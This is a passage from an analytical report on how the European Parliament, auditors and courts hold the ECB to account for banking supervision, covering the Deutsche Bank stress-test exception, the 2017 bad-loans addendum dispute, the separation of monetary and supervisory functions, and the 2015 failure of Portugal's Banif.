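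American supervisors also keep their bank ratings confidential, along with their examination reports on banks that are still open. The contrast with the ECB is therefore sharpest for failed banks, where disclosure can no longer cause a run on the bank itself. The remaining worry is that depositors might look for similar weaknesses at other banks.

Europe has also become somewhat more open. Since 2020 the ECB has published the extra capital it requires from individual banks, which it used to leave to the banks to disclose. It publishes the result of its yearly assessment but not the reasoning.

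### Deutsche Bank's exception

The dispute over Deutsche Bank's 2016 stress test shows how much MEPs could find out. The test started from banks' balance sheets at the end of 2015, but the ECB let Deutsche Bank count the proceeds of its unfinished Hua Xia sale. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2016 that this exception had raised the bank's main capital ratio in the test's simulated recession from 7.4% to 7.8%.

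The 2016 test had no pass mark, so the difference would not have decided whether Deutsche Bank passed. But investors were nervous about the bank that autumn, and other banks wanted to know why they had not received the same treatment. When the ECB answered the nine letters from MEPs, it copied much of its first reply into the later ones, including its point that other banks had not asked for the exception.

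The repeated answers were not necessarily evasive, since the letters asked much the same thing. The replies gave reasons and discussed a named bank, which the ECB usually avoids. In the early years it sometimes refused to answer questions about named banks (Akbik found 24 refusals on grounds of secrecy). Later it more often explained how it would treat any bank in that situation.

MEPs couldn't check the explanation because they couldn't see Deutsche Bank's request or the ECB's assessment of it, and they didn't know whether other banks had been told that they could ask. The last point matters most for the ECB's defence. If banks generally knew they could ask, those that didn't had themselves to blame. If only Deutsche Bank thought to try, or had a hint, the exception looks much more like a favour. The sale did close by the end of the year, which supports the ECB's judgment about the risk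 but doesn't show whether it treated banks equally.

Formal confidential meetings are meant for questions like this, and ECON's chair could have used one to ask Nouy to go through the request and the reasons behind the decision with the committee's leaders. If the ECB official's account is right, nobody asked. Perhaps MEPs were reluctant because anyone who heard the explanation in secret would have had to be careful about every later public remark on the subject. Without the meeting, they were free to criticise the ECB, but they had only a newspaper article to go on. In Akbik's view, MEPs are eager to challenge supervisory decisions but rarely have the information to do it.

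By 2021 any business secrets in the file were more than five years old, so under *Baumeister* they would normally have lost their protection. The ECB might still have refused access, citing its supervisory methods, but it would have found it harder to argue that a completed share sale needed secrecy.

### The auditors and the withheld documents

The European Court of Auditors also sees non-public material, but it publishes its conclusions. It has narrower powers over the ECB than over other EU institutions. The Statute limits it to examining the "operational efficiency of the management of the ECB", and the SSM Regulation applies the same test to supervision.

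The ECB and the European Court of Auditors soon disagreed about what "operational efficiency" covers. In a November 2016 special report on the SSM's first years, the auditors complained that the ECB had withheld many of the documents they needed. The ECB considered these documents unrelated to operational efficiency, while the auditors held that it was for them to decide what an audit required. Without the documents, they wrote, they could only partly assess how efficiently the ECB ran its governance, its monitoring of banks and its on-site inspections. They also warned of an audit gap, since some national audit offices had had wider powers over the supervisors of large banks before 2014.

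The problem came up again in a January 2018 report on how the ECB manages banks in crisis. The auditors could study its procedures, but the ECB would not give them evidence of how it had applied those procedures to actual banks. They therefore reached no conclusion on the more important question of whether crisis management worked in practice.

In October 2019 the ECB and the auditors announced a memorandum of understanding on how the auditors obtain the information they need to audit supervision, including confidential information about individual banks, and how they must protect it. Later work suggests that access improved. For a 2023 report on credit risk, the auditors examined the ECB's supervision of a sample of banks and criticised the ECB for not raising capital requirements enough when banks faced higher risks, which they could hardly have done from procedures alone.

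The memorandum did not change the auditors' legal mandate. The ECB still describes their role as auditing the operational efficiency of its supervisory tasks, which may not cover whether a particular bank should have received an exception. The memorandum is also only an agreement between the two institutions, so a disagreement over its meaning could reopen the dispute over access.

### Whether secret oversight is accountability to the public

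A confidential meeting can supply two of the three parts of accountability, information and reasons, very well. The Chair can explain more than she could in public, and MEPs can press harder, with no cameras to perform for. Fromage suggests that small meetings might make up for the size of ECON, which the former British central banker Paul Tucker considers too large to oversee monetary policy effectively.

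If five MEPs conclude that the ECB acted badly, they cannot take that conclusion to the committee, where Parliament would have to act on it. They also may not announce that they were satisfied. Voters therefore can't tell whether their representatives asked hard questions or accepted easy answers, and can't reward or punish them for either. Akbik makes the related point that confidential accountability invites the suspicion that there is something to hide.

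No supervisor is fully open, so a fairer comparison is with earlier national practice. German finance ministers also dealt with BaFin largely in private before 2014, but they could act on what they learned, and voters could hold the government responsible for the result. ECON's leaders can't give the ECB orders, so publicity is one of their few means of pressure, and they can't publicize what they learn in a confidential meeting.

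Oversight by a few people bound to secrecy is thus a check on the ECB on the public's behalf. It is useful if the ECB behaves better because it expects informed questions, but it does not make the ECB accountable to the public. The auditors, though limited by a narrow mandate, come closer with much the same material, because they keep the files secret but publish conclusions that anyone can quote at the next hearing.

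Several proposals would move Parliament's own rights in that direction. Akbik's earlier policy paper, *Holding the Supervisor to Account* (Maricut-Akbik 2018), recommends identifying circumstances in which the ECB could disclose past supervisory decisions. The five-year rule in *Baumeister* is a natural starting point. Disclosure would come too late to influence the decision, and often after the responsible Chair had left office, but supervisors would know that someone would eventually read the file.

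*SSM and the SRB accountability at European level*, a study for Parliament by Brito Bastos and Zeitlin, instead proposes in its *Main recommendations* that the ECB publish regular summaries of recently completed internal quality reviews, with confidential information removed, for Parliament and the Council to use in their scrutiny. This would need no change in the law, and MEPs would learn about recurring weaknesses while there was still time to ask what the ECB was doing about them. However, the ECB would choose what to remove from criticism of its own work, and MEPs would not have learned anything about Deutsche Bank from the summaries.

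A smaller change would let ECON's leaders say publicly that a confidential meeting had taken place, what general subject it covered and whether they were satisfied with the answers. The ECB and Parliament would have to relax the ban on press statements and take care during a crisis, when news of a meeting about one bank could frighten depositors. That risk would have been small for a closed case such as the 2016 stress test.

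## Making the ECB change a decision

An MEP who has seen the file on a bank still can't order the ECB to decide differently. Parliament can criticise the ECB in a resolution, set up an inquiry or help change the laws that the ECB applies. Banks can challenge the ECB's decisions in court. Researchers have found only one clear case of MEPs getting the ECB to change course on supervision, in a dispute over bad loans in 2017.

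### Yearly resolutions and the ECB's replies

Each year ECON drafts a resolution on the banking union and the full Parliament votes on it. MEPs adopted the latest one on 30 April 2026 by 376 votes to 187, with 17 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The ECB has no duty to act on a resolution, but it publishes a written reply.

In May 2025, MEPs urged banks still operating in Russia to leave quickly. The ECB replied that supervised banks had cut their direct exposure to Russia by 64% between the start of the full-scale war and the end of 2024, and that it had asked the remaining banks to speed up their withdrawal and report their progress regularly. It added that it acted on the basis of risks to banks, and that member states were responsible for identifying sanctions breaches.

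All of that reduction came before the resolution, and Buch had already told ECON in March 2025 that the ECB was pressing banks to withdraw. MEPs therefore received an account of an existing policy, with no visible change to it. They did not repeat the call in 2026, and the ECB did not mention Russia in that year's reply. MEPs may have been satisfied, or other subjects may have crowded the issue out.

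MEPs address many of their requests to bodies other than the ECB. In both years they wanted the Commission to review its "equivalence decisions" for countries that had not adopted the Basel III capital standards. These decisions let EU banks treat exposures to a country's banks as favourably as exposures to EU banks. The ECB's *Feedback on the European Parliament's resolution on Banking Union* (2026) gave much the same answer as a year earlier, that the matter was for the Commission and needed careful assessment. Most of the specific demands in the 2026 resolution were for the Commission, the Council, member states or the banks. When MEPs addressed supervisors, they asked them to stay forward-looking and monitor risks, requests that supervisors had no reason to refuse.

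### Committees of inquiry

Article 226 TFEU lets Parliament set up a temporary committee of inquiry, at the request of a quarter of its members, to investigate alleged breaches of EU law or maladministration in applying it. The ECB promised in the Interinstitutional Agreement to cooperate with such a committee. An ECB official quoted in *Overseeing the European Central Bank in Banking Supervision* said in October 2018 that Parliament had not yet used this power on banking supervision. The two committees of inquiry Parliament set up between 2019 and 2024 investigated the transport of live animals and the use of spyware.

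A committee of inquiry could spend months on a single case, such as Deutsche Bank's stress test, whereas ECON has a few minutes of a hearing. But a committee of inquiry cannot punish a witness who refuses to appear, and the law on professional secrecy would still apply. It also cannot investigate facts that a court is examining, and large bank failures tend to end up in court. After the authorities sold the failing Banco Popular to Santander for one euro in June 2017, investors who had lost their money brought about a hundred cases before the EU's General Court. An inquiry into the same facts would have had to wait for years.

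### The review board and the courts

A bank that objects to a supervisory decision can ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review, a panel of five independent experts, to examine it. The panel's opinion does not bind the ECB. The Supervisory Board considers the opinion and sends the Governing Council a new draft, which can repeat the original decision, amend it or withdraw it. The panel has usually received a handful of requests a year. Banks and their shareholders have brought dozens of cases before the General Court, whose judgments they or the ECB can appeal to the Court of Justice.

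In July 2018 the General Court ruled for six French banks in a dispute over the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. French banks must pass on part of certain regulated savings deposits to a state-owned institution, the Caisse des dépôts. EU law allowed supervisors to leave this money out of the ratio, but the ECB had refused. The court annulled the refusals because the ECB's reasoning would have made the exemption almost useless, and because the ECB had not looked closely enough at how the savings scheme worked. In 2019 the ECB let the Crédit Agricole group leave out all of the money, except at its subsidiary Crédit Lyonnais, which could leave out only 66%.

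Crédit Lyonnais sued over the rest and won in the General Court, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in May 2023, ruling that the lower court had replaced the ECB's assessment with its own. Judges can therefore make the ECB examine a case properly and explain its decision, but they will not redo a supervisor's assessment of risk.

The courts also changed how the ECB explains its fines. In July 2020 the General Court annulled fines on Crédit Agricole and two of its subsidiaries because the ECB had not shown how it arrived at the amounts. The court did not overturn the finding that the banks had broken the rules. In March 2021 the ECB published a guide to how it sets fines.

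These judgments have had more effect on supervisory decisions than any parliamentary resolution, but they mostly fix decisions that were too strict, because those are the ones banks challenge. A bank that benefits from leniency has no reason to complain. Its depositors and the taxpayers who may have to rescue it usually don't know about the leniency and would struggle to get a hearing in court. Objections to leniency would normally have to come from MEPs, who lack the information to make them.

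### Changing the law

Parliament has the most power over the ECB's supervision when it writes banking law. It adopts the capital rules for banks jointly with the Council, which votes by qualified majority, and the ECB has to apply the result. New rules can settle a disagreement about how supervisors should treat all banks, but they can't reverse a decision about one bank.

By contrast, the Council can change the SSM Regulation only by a unanimous vote, and it only has to consult Parliament and the ECB. Amtenbrink and Markakis compare this with the law on winding up large banks, the other main part of the banking union, which Parliament and the Council adopted as equals. They find the difference hard to justify, since Parliament is the only directly elected EU institution.

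### The dispute over bad loans

A loan is non-performing when the borrower is more than 90 days behind with payments or is unlikely to repay in full. Banks set aside money, called provisions, to cover the losses they expect on such loans. Accounting rules leave banks some room to judge how much to set aside. A bank that sets aside too little looks safer than it is and has a reason to keep waiting for a borrower who will never pay.

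In autumn 2017 the large euro area banks still had about €865 billion of non-performing loans, most of them left over from the financial crisis. The ECB had published guidance on managing these loans that March. On 28 September its Governing Council approved a public consultation on an addendum, as Draghi (2017) told Parliament's president, Antonio Tajani.

The draft, published on 4 October, gave numbers for the first time. The ECB expected banks to cover new unsecured bad loans in full within two years, and loans backed by collateral within seven. If an unsecured loan of €100 million went bad and the bank had set aside only €60 million after two years, the ECB would expect it to subtract the missing €40 million from its capital. Banks would have to comply or explain why the expectation was not justified in their case. The addendum would apply to loans that went bad from 1 January 2018, less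 than three months after the draft appeared.

Tajani wrote to Draghi on 9 October to question the ECB's authority to do this. Markus Ferber, a German MEP from the same centre-right group, also feared that it was bypassing legislators. "The ECB should show some modesty," he said, according to Gulf Times' *ECB defends plan to tackle bad debt*.

In a letter to Tajani on 13 October, Nouy (2017) denied that the draft created any new obligations. Supervisors would look at each bank separately before deciding whether to demand more provisions, she wrote, so no demand would be automatic. She cited a report published two days earlier in which the Commission encouraged the ECB to use all its powers against inadequate provisions. She also noted that the ECB had held a consultation, which the law did not require, and had sent ECON the draft in advance.

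Several ECON members had meanwhile asked Parliament's Legal Service for an opinion. Its lawyers replied in early November that the ECB "does not have the competence to adopt the Addendum", because the document laid down binding general rules for all the banks under the ECB's direct supervision. FIRSTonline's *EU on Npl* quotes the passage.

The hearing on 9 November was one of the most heated of the ECB's early years as a supervisor. MEPs from different groups objected that the ECB had exceeded its mandate and left too little time for comments. They also complained that comply-or-explain reversed the burden of proof by making banks show that their provisions were adequate, when the supervisor should have to show that they were not. The Italian financial news site BeBeez reported that Nouy insisted the addendum was within the ECB's powers. But she conceded that some of the wording could be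 clearer and was willing to consider a later starting date.

Two weeks later the Council's lawyers reached a similar conclusion. The Council of the European Union's *Contribution of the Legal Service* (2017) is a restricted document that the Green MEP Sven Giegold put on his website. The lawyers wrote that it was not for them to rule on the legality of an ECB instrument, and then explained why the SSM Regulation did not allow this one:

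1. The Treaty lets the Council give the ECB only "specific tasks" in supervision. General rules for banks belong to the EU's legislators, partly because they apply in countries outside the euro as well.
2. The ECB can require a particular bank to set aside more, in circumstances that the SSM Regulation lists. It can't impose the same requirement on all banks at once.
3. Calling a text guidance does not make it non-binding. Its wording, its context and the intention behind it also count, and a bank that ignored this draft risked supervisory measures.

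On the third point they cited a case that the ECB had lost. In a policy paper, the ECB had said that clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, should be located in the euro area if they handled large volumes in euros. The United Kingdom challenged the paper. The ECB argued that it had no legal force, but the General Court annulled the location policy in March 2015. Parliament could have brought the same kind of case over the addendum.

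Roberto Gualtieri, who chaired ECON, wrote to the ECB again on 30 November. Nouy (2017) replied on 6 December, calling the MEPs' comments and the lawyers' advice "extremely valuable". She promised to review the wording on automatic measures and the January date, though the Supervisory Board and the Governing Council would have to approve any change.

The Governing Council adopted the final version on 2 March 2018 (ECB, *Feedback statement*, 2018), and the ECB published it on 15 March. The ECB (2018) now described its expectations as a starting point for dialogue with each bank. Sharon Donnery of Ireland's central bank, who led the ECB's work on bad loans, confirmed that day that the text would apply to loans that turned bad from 1 April (Donnery (2018)).

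The ECB did not change the two-year and seven-year limits. Agence Europe's *ECB's revised addendum setting prudential expectations for new non-performing loans published* (2018) reported that for loans with collateral the ECB would expect the first provisions after three years, with provisions rising until the seventh. MEPs had won a three-month delay and clearer limits on what the ECB could demand, but the ECB kept the substance of its policy.

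Parliament and the Council settled the argument a year later, in April 2019, by adopting a binding minimum for provisions, with longer time limits than the ECB's for some loans. That August the ECB aligned its expectations for new bad loans with the law.

| | ECB draft, October 2017 | ECB final text, March 2018 | EU law, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover for unsecured loans | After 2 years | After 2 years | After 3 years |
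| Full cover for secured loans | After 7 years | After 7 years | After 7 years, or 9 if secured on property |
| Applies to | Loans turning bad from 1 January 2018 | Loans turning bad from 1 April 2018 | Bad loans granted from 26 April 2019 |
| Legal force | Comply or explain | Non-binding, start of a dialogue | Binding |

### Why the ECB gave way

Akbik attributes the result to MEPs from different groups acting together, backed by legal advice. This explanation is convincing but incomplete, because MEPs had also joined forces over Deutsche Bank's stress test, with nine letters and a heated hearing, and the ECB did not change its position.

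Secrecy made a large difference. The ECB had published the whole draft addendum, so MEPs could quote the sentences they objected to, but in the Deutsche Bank case they had only a newspaper article and the ECB's own explanation. The kind of question also mattered, because MEPs can't easily dispute a supervisor's view of how risky a loan is, while Parliament's lawyers can answer the legal question of whether the ECB may write general rules.

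The Council's lawyers pointed out a difference that helps to explain this. The ECB both designs and applies monetary policy, but in supervision it carries out a policy that legislators have written, so MEPs can compare what it does with the law they passed. Parliament could not have challenged an interest rate decision in the same way, since no law specifies the rate.

The timing also helped, because the consultation was still open and the ECB could present the changes as a response to comments without reversing a decision it had already taken. The Council's lawyers had taken Parliament's side, and the ECB risked defeat in court if it changed nothing. Banks and their associations were also objecting, so nobody can say how much of the rewording was due to MEPs.

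Some MEPs thought the ECB was right. In *Urgent need for action on bad loans*, Giegold argued that banks were better off knowing in advance what the supervisor expected than being surprised by a decision later. He compared the addendum to the Commission's published guidance on how it judges state aid. He wrote that Parliament and the Council should legislate if they disliked the content, and they later passed legislation.

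As his objection highlights, the one time MEPs made the ECB change course, the change favoured the banks. Tajani and Gualtieri are both Italian, and Italian banks held a large share of the bad loans, so national interests may have played a part alongside concern for Parliament's powers. The legal argument was still sound, and the addendum covered only new bad loans. But the supervisor is independent partly to protect it from politicians who want gentler treatment for banks at home.

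### No yardstick and few consequences

Amtenbrink and Markakis argue that Parliament lacks a clear standard for judging the ECB's performance as a supervisor and has little power to act if it finds that performance poor.

The lack of an agreed standard for judging the ECB's supervision shows in MEPs' questions. Amtenbrink and Markakis studied 13 hearings and found that MEPs did not explicitly ask whether the ECB was achieving its objectives. They asked about the health of the banking sector or of particular banks. Less than two weeks after the sale of Banco Popular, several MEPs treated the bank's collapse as a failure of supervision, while Nouy regarded the authorities' handling of it as a modest success, and neither side had an agreed standard that would settle the matter.

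The European Court of Auditors has suggested indicators that supervisors use elsewhere, including the number of bank failures, the losses they cause, changes in banks' risk scores, and surveys of public confidence. All of these have drawbacks. For example, a strict supervisor may close more banks than a lax one, and a confidence survey could reward a supervisor for keeping quiet about problems. It is also hard to tell how much supervision contributed to good results. Non-performing loans fell from over 7% of all loans in 2015 to 1.9% at the end of 2025, partly because the economy recovered and banks sold many bad loans to investors.

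The ECB has since promised to measure whether its supervision is effective and to include indicators on the progress of its current reforms in its annual reports. This should give MEPs something definite to ask about. But the ECB will choose the indicators itself, and a reform can finish on time without making banks safer.

According to Amtenbrink and Markakis, an overseer could in principle respond to an agency's poor performance by dismissing its officials, overruling its decisions, cutting its funding or changing its legal basis. Parliament can do none of these to the ECB on its own. It can't have the Chair removed for poor results, and it doesn't control the supervision budget, which the ECB funds through a yearly fee on banks.

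Parliament's veto over the appointment of the Chair is also a weaker sanction than it seems. If MEPs reject a candidate to punish the ECB for a decision, the Governing Council members who adopted it keep their seats. Amtenbrink and Markakis therefore want appointments to the ECB's Executive Board to require Parliament's consent, much as the US Senate confirms the governors of the Federal Reserve. This would need a treaty change, and it would not cover the heads of the national central banks, who hold most of the seats on the Governing Council.

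Another argument for real consequences is that if Parliament had the power to act, voters could judge how it used that power. When a bank fails now, MEPs can criticise the ECB, and nobody can blame them for not having done more.

### Would stronger sanctions end the ECB's independence?

Defenders of the present rules can reply that Parliament's weakness is deliberate. Supervisors often have to choose between closing a weak bank now, with visible losses, and letting it carry on in the hope that it recovers. If MEPs could dismiss the Chair for poor results, she would be tempted to wait rather than have a bank fail during her term, and waiting usually makes the eventual losses larger. A power to overrule decisions would be worse, because every bank in trouble would seek allies in Parliament.

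Control over the budget carries a similar risk. Before 2008, the American regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac depended on Congress for its yearly funding, and the two companies lobbied Congress to keep the regulator weak. The US government had to take over both companies in September 2008.

These objections are strong when a sanction could influence how the ECB treats a particular bank, but they don't justify leaving Parliament out of changes to the SSM Regulation, which sets the terms for every bank. Amtenbrink and Markakis call the appeal to independence "somewhat misplaced" here, because the Council, which is also a political body, can already amend the Regulation. They also argue that a clear, published standard would protect the ECB from undue political pressure, since a supervisor that could show it had met its targets could answer critics whose real complaint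 was about a bank in their own country.

But giving Parliament a veto over changes to the SSM Regulation would do little to make the ECB more accountable. Every government must already agree to an amendment, so another veto would make the Regulation harder to change and the threat of changing it even less believable. Parliament would gain real influence only if the Council could also decide by qualified majority, as it does for the capital rules. EU governments could make that switch without a full treaty revision, but only unanimously, and any national parliament could block it.

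## Keeping separate functions apart inside one institution

MEPs' rights to answers and records depend on whether a decision belongs to the ECB's monetary policy or its banking supervision. Two-track oversight therefore needs a workable boundary between the two functions, and the ECB itself usually decides which side a question falls on.

### How the two jobs can conflict

Higher interest rates hurt banks that have made long loans at a fixed rate, because those banks keep earning the old rate while paying depositors more, and the bonds they own lose value. If the central bank also supervises such a bank, its officials know how close the bank is to failing and will share the blame if it fails. They may then raise rates later, or by less, than is needed to control inflation.

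Central bank credit creates a similar temptation. Banks routinely borrow from the Eurosystem, which consists of the ECB and the euro area's national central banks, and pledge bonds or other assets as security. The Eurosystem is supposed to lend only to sound banks. But if supervisors have misjudged a bank, further lending can keep it open and hide their mistake for a while. Monetary policy can also influence supervision, if supervisors let banks lend freely in a recession because that suits the central bank's monetary aims.

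Splitting the jobs between two institutions also has drawbacks. A lender of last resort needs to know whether a bank is sound, and it can learn this faster from colleagues than from another agency. In 2007 Britain's Financial Services Authority supervised the mortgage lender Northern Rock, while the Bank of England decided whether to lend to it. The authorities were slow to coordinate, and customers queued outside the branches to take out their money. Britain moved banking supervision back to its central bank in 2013.

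### The rules on separation

EU governments put monetary policy and banking supervision in one institution, the ECB, but tried to keep them separate. According to *United in diversity*, an academic study of how the two functions relate, Germany insisted on a strict separation, which led to Article 25 of the SSM Regulation. Under that article, supervision must neither interfere with monetary policy nor be determined by it. Supervisory staff must work in separate units with separate reporting lines, and the Governing Council must discuss supervision in separate meetings with separate agendas. The ECB must also report to Parliament and the Council on how it complies.

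The ECB set out the details of the separation in a decision of 17 September 2014, which EUR-Lex (2014), the EU's online law database, lists as still in force. Draghi announced its publication to ECON five days later. He also said the ECB would separate the two teams physically, according to Agence Europe's *Monetary policy and banking supervision are properly separated* (2014). Most of the ECB moved to a new tower in the east of Frankfurt that winter, while the supervisors stayed in the city centre.

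Under the decision, supervisory staff answer to the Chair and Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board on the substance of their work. They answer to the Executive Board on organisation, personnel and administration, and *Decision (EU) 2017/933 of the European Central Bank* (2017) restates this role for the Executive Board. The Executive Board must consult the Chair and Vice-Chair on the internal structure, but it makes the final decision. Five of its six members have no seat on the Supervisory Board, and all six take part in interest rate decisions. Executive Board members can influence how many inspectors there are, though they can't tell an inspector what to conclude about a bank.

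In its 2016 report on the SSM, where it also complained about withheld documents, the European Court of Auditors saw a risk to the supervisors' independence because the Supervisory Board did not control its own budget and staffing.

The auditors were also uneasy about the ECB's shared services. Some departments, such as the legal service, work for both the supervisory and monetary sides so that the ECB doesn't have to pay for them twice. The 2014 decision allows this where it creates no conflict of interest, and exempts these departments from the limits on exchanging confidential information with the two sides. But a lawyer who advises the supervisors on a failing bank can't forget what she learned when she later advises the monetary side on credit to that bank. The auditors wanted the ECB to assess the risks and monitor compliance.

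### Passing information across the wall

The side that holds a piece of confidential information normally decides whether the other side may see it. The side asking must show that it needs the information for its own task. If the two disagree, the Executive Board decides. The conditions become stricter as the information becomes more revealing:

| Confidential information | Condition for sharing it |
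|---|---|
| Totals that reveal no individual bank and no pending policy decision | Request and need to know |
| Banks' regular supervisory reports, with names removed | Request and need to know |
| The same reports with names, and other raw data | Request, need to know and Executive Board approval |
| Assessments and policy recommendations | Request, need to know and express Executive Board authorisation |
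| Anything relevant to an emergency | Both sides must share it without delay |

The side that receives information must analyse it independently and base its decision only on that analysis. The monetary side may learn that a bank's capital has fallen, but it should not simply adopt the supervisors' opinion of the bank.

The strictest limits cover supervisors' opinions because they carry the most influence. A central banker who reads that supervisors expect three large banks to fail if rates rise again will find that prediction hard to ignore. A table of capital ratios contains much of the same warning but leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. However, the Executive Board, which prepares monetary policy and votes on it, controls access to the most sensitive material. Giving that task to someone with no vote on interest rates would have been more consistent with keeping the two functions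 separate.

The limits on sharing information do not apply in an emergency. This is sensible, since a central bank can't decide on a rescue loan without knowing the state of the bank. But the temptation to spare a bank is also greatest in an emergency, so the limits give the least protection when the conflict is sharpest.

### The non-objection procedure and the Mediation Panel

The Supervisory Board exists only because of the SSM Regulation, and the Treaty does not recognise it as a decision-making body. *United in diversity* explains that the Governing Council therefore has to take any binding decision on the ECB's behalf. The non-objection procedure works around this by treating the Governing Council as having consented unless it objects.

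The Governing Council may accept or reject a draft, but it may not rewrite it or start a supervisory case itself. These limits matter more than the short deadline for objecting. If governors could amend drafts, a governor could ask for a slightly lower capital requirement for a bank at home, and nobody outside would notice. To get the same result now, the Governing Council must reject the whole draft and explain why, including to ECON's chair.

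The Governing Council may object to the Supervisory Board's draft decisions on monetary policy grounds, although under Article 25 monetary policy must not determine supervision. The procedure therefore permits some interference, provided the Governing Council states it openly. The Supervisory Board has no equivalent right to object to a monetary policy decision that would weaken the banks.

If a national supervisor disagrees with an objection, the case can go to the Mediation Panel. Each participating country picks one member from either the Governing Council or the Supervisory Board, each member has one vote, and a simple majority decides. The Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board chairs the panel but is not a member. The panel's opinion does not bind the Supervisory Board or the Governing Council.

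The panel is a weak safeguard because the Governing Council can object again, and some panel members may have taken part in the first objection. It was most useful to countries that joined the SSM without adopting the euro, because they had no governor on the Governing Council. Bulgaria was in that position from October 2020 until it adopted the euro in January 2026. The ECB now supervises banks only in euro countries, and each of them has a governor on the Governing Council who can speak up before it objects.

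### Where the two jobs meet again

All the separate reporting lines end in the Governing Council. Its members discuss interest rates and supervision under separate agendas, but they are the same people, and the rules cannot stop them from remembering in one meeting what they learned in the other.

Many governors, including those of Portugal, Spain and Italy, also run the authority that supervises banks in their own country. The ECB's 2014 decision covers the ECB's own staff and bodies, so it does not separate monetary policy from supervision inside a national central bank. A governor can receive a briefing on a weak domestic bank from her own supervisors and vote on euro area monetary policy in the same week.

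The separation is hardest to maintain when the Eurosystem decides whether a particular bank may borrow. Only financially sound banks qualify, so the monetary side must assess the bank's health itself, much as a supervisor does. The 2014 decision provides for this overlap by requiring the ECB to keep each assessment from distorting the other.

### Banif's last weekend

Banif, a small Portuguese bank that failed in December 2015, illustrates this overlap. The Portuguese state had put money into it in 2013. In mid-December 2015, a television report that the bank was about to close set off heavy withdrawals.

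On Thursday 17 December Banco de Portugal proposed that the Governing Council freeze Banif's borrowing from the Eurosystem at the amount it already owed. The Governing Council agreed and added an ultimatum, which Draghi (2016) described in a letter to José Manuel Fernandes, a Portuguese MEP. The authorities had until the end of the weekend to sell Banif or put it into resolution, the procedure for dealing with failing banks. Otherwise the bank would lose access to Eurosystem credit and have to repay all it had borrowed on Monday 21 December.

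No bank could have met that demand during a run. On Saturday Banco de Portugal declared Banif failing or likely to fail and began selling its business, and on Sunday it announced a sale to the Santander group.

A Portuguese newspaper later reported, citing Governing Council minutes, that the restrictions were Banco de Portugal's idea. Banco de Portugal replied that its own proposal would not have reduced the credit available to Banif, and that the ECB's decision "went beyond the proposal", according to The Portugal News.

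The Governing Council took the decision under its monetary policy rules, which require borrowers to be sound, and Draghi gave prudence as the reason. The decision also set the timetable for closing a bank that the ECB did not directly supervise, though it did not necessarily cause the closure. Banif was already losing deposits, and Portugal had its own reason to hurry, because new EU rules from 1 January 2016 would have made large depositors more likely to share the losses. Article 25 was mainly meant to prevent the monetary side from sparing weak banks, and that clearly did not happen here.

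Banco de Portugal supervised Banif, was in charge of its resolution and, as a member of the Eurosystem, proposed the credit freeze. Neither Article 25 nor the European Parliament's oversight covered this combination of roles in a national institution.

### Which ECB answers for Banif?

Nuno Melo's twelve letters about Banif were subject to this arrangement. Answering two of them on 3 March 2016, Nouy (2016) wrote that Banco de Portugal "would be the right addressee" for his question on the resolution. She referred questions about the new European rules to the Single Resolution Board and declined to discuss individual banks, citing professional secrecy.

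She passed other letters to the ECB's President. On 17 May Draghi (2016) wrote that in the years before 2014 the ECB had helped to negotiate Portugal's international rescue programme but had no supervisory tasks. On 7 June Draghi (2016) wrote that the Vice-President, Vítor Constâncio, had taken no part in decisions on Banif's supervision or resolution, but had attended the Governing Council meeting that decided on the bank's access to credit.

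Two letters of 31 May show how scattered the answers were. Draghi (2016) confirmed to Melo that Banco de Portugal had proposed limiting Banif's credit, but he did not mention the ultimatum, which he described to Fernandes the same day. Each MEP may have received a fair answer to his question, and both letters are public, but a reader needs both to see that the Governing Council did more than Banco de Portugal had proposed.

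ECON's chair had forwarded Fernandes's letter, and some of Melo's, on 12 April, so the replies took seven weeks. The Interinstitutional Agreement sets a five-week limit for questions about supervision, but the ECB treated these as questions about monetary policy, to which the limit doesn't apply.

*Overseeing the European Central Bank in Banking Supervision* uses the case to show how hard it is to tell whether an institution really lacks competence over a matter or is "passing the buck". Melo's problem was that no one person had to explain how the credit decision and the resolution fitted together.

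He and Fernandes learned more from the President than from the Chair, even though Parliament oversees the President under the looser rules. Draghi could give dates and conditions because Banco de Portugal had consulted the Governing Council, which had agreed to release that information. This was a one-off decision, and MEPs had no right to such a decision.

The formal confidential meetings would not have helped either, because the Interinstitutional Agreement excludes confidential information about monetary policy and the ECB's other non-supervisory tasks. ECON's leaders could have asked the Chair there how the ECB had overseen Banco de Portugal's supervision, but not why the Governing Council had set the Monday deadline. The ECB and Parliament could close part of this gap without changing the law by having the President and the Chair answer jointly whenever a case involves both.

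### Does the separation hold?

Direct evidence is scarce because the meetings are secret and the ECB writes the compliance reports that Parliament receives. Outsiders mostly have to judge from the design of the rules or the ECB's behaviour.

Nika (2020), in *The ECB's Independence and the Principle of Separation*, finds that the SSM Regulation gives the ECB a high level of independence in supervision. But she argues that the EU framework, and the separation principle in particular, puts the ECB's overall independence at risk. If supervision and monetary policy are not kept fully apart, political pressure over a bank could reach the people who set interest rates.

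The ECB does not seem to have spared banks since 2022. It raised rates steeply, and in October 2022 it also worsened the terms of cheap loans it had made to banks during the pandemic, which reduced profits they were counting on. On 16 March 2023, the day after Credit Suisse's share price collapsed, it raised rates by another half point. But inflation was then above 8%, so the case for raising rates was very strong. A banking crisis with inflation only slightly above 2% would be a harder test, and the ECB has not yet faced one as a supervisor.

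Some American evidence suggests that monetary policy can also influence supervision. In a 2005 study, the economist Vasso Ioannidou compared the Federal Reserve with two other federal bank supervisors that have no monetary policy role. When the Federal Reserve tightened monetary policy, it became less strict with the banks it supervised, while the other two did not change in the same way. One explanation is that it was compensating banks for the pressure of higher rates. The study covers a different country and a supervisor with no equivalent of Article 25, so it shows that the conflict can affect behaviour but not that it does so at the ECB.

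Researchers could run a similar test in Europe if the ECB published more about its measures against individual banks. Without such data, MEPs can ask whether the Governing Council has objected to any Supervisory Board drafts and how often the Executive Board has allowed assessments to be shared between the supervisory and monetary policy functions. Yearly totals would give Parliament better evidence than a statement that the ECB has followed its rules, without identifying any bank.

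### T2, a system the ECB runs and oversees

The Treaty also gives the Eurosystem the task of promoting the smooth operation of payment systems. The Eurosystem does this partly by running its own systems and partly by overseeing both these and private ones. Article 25 separates bank supervision from the ECB's other tasks, but it doesn't separate running a payment system from overseeing it.

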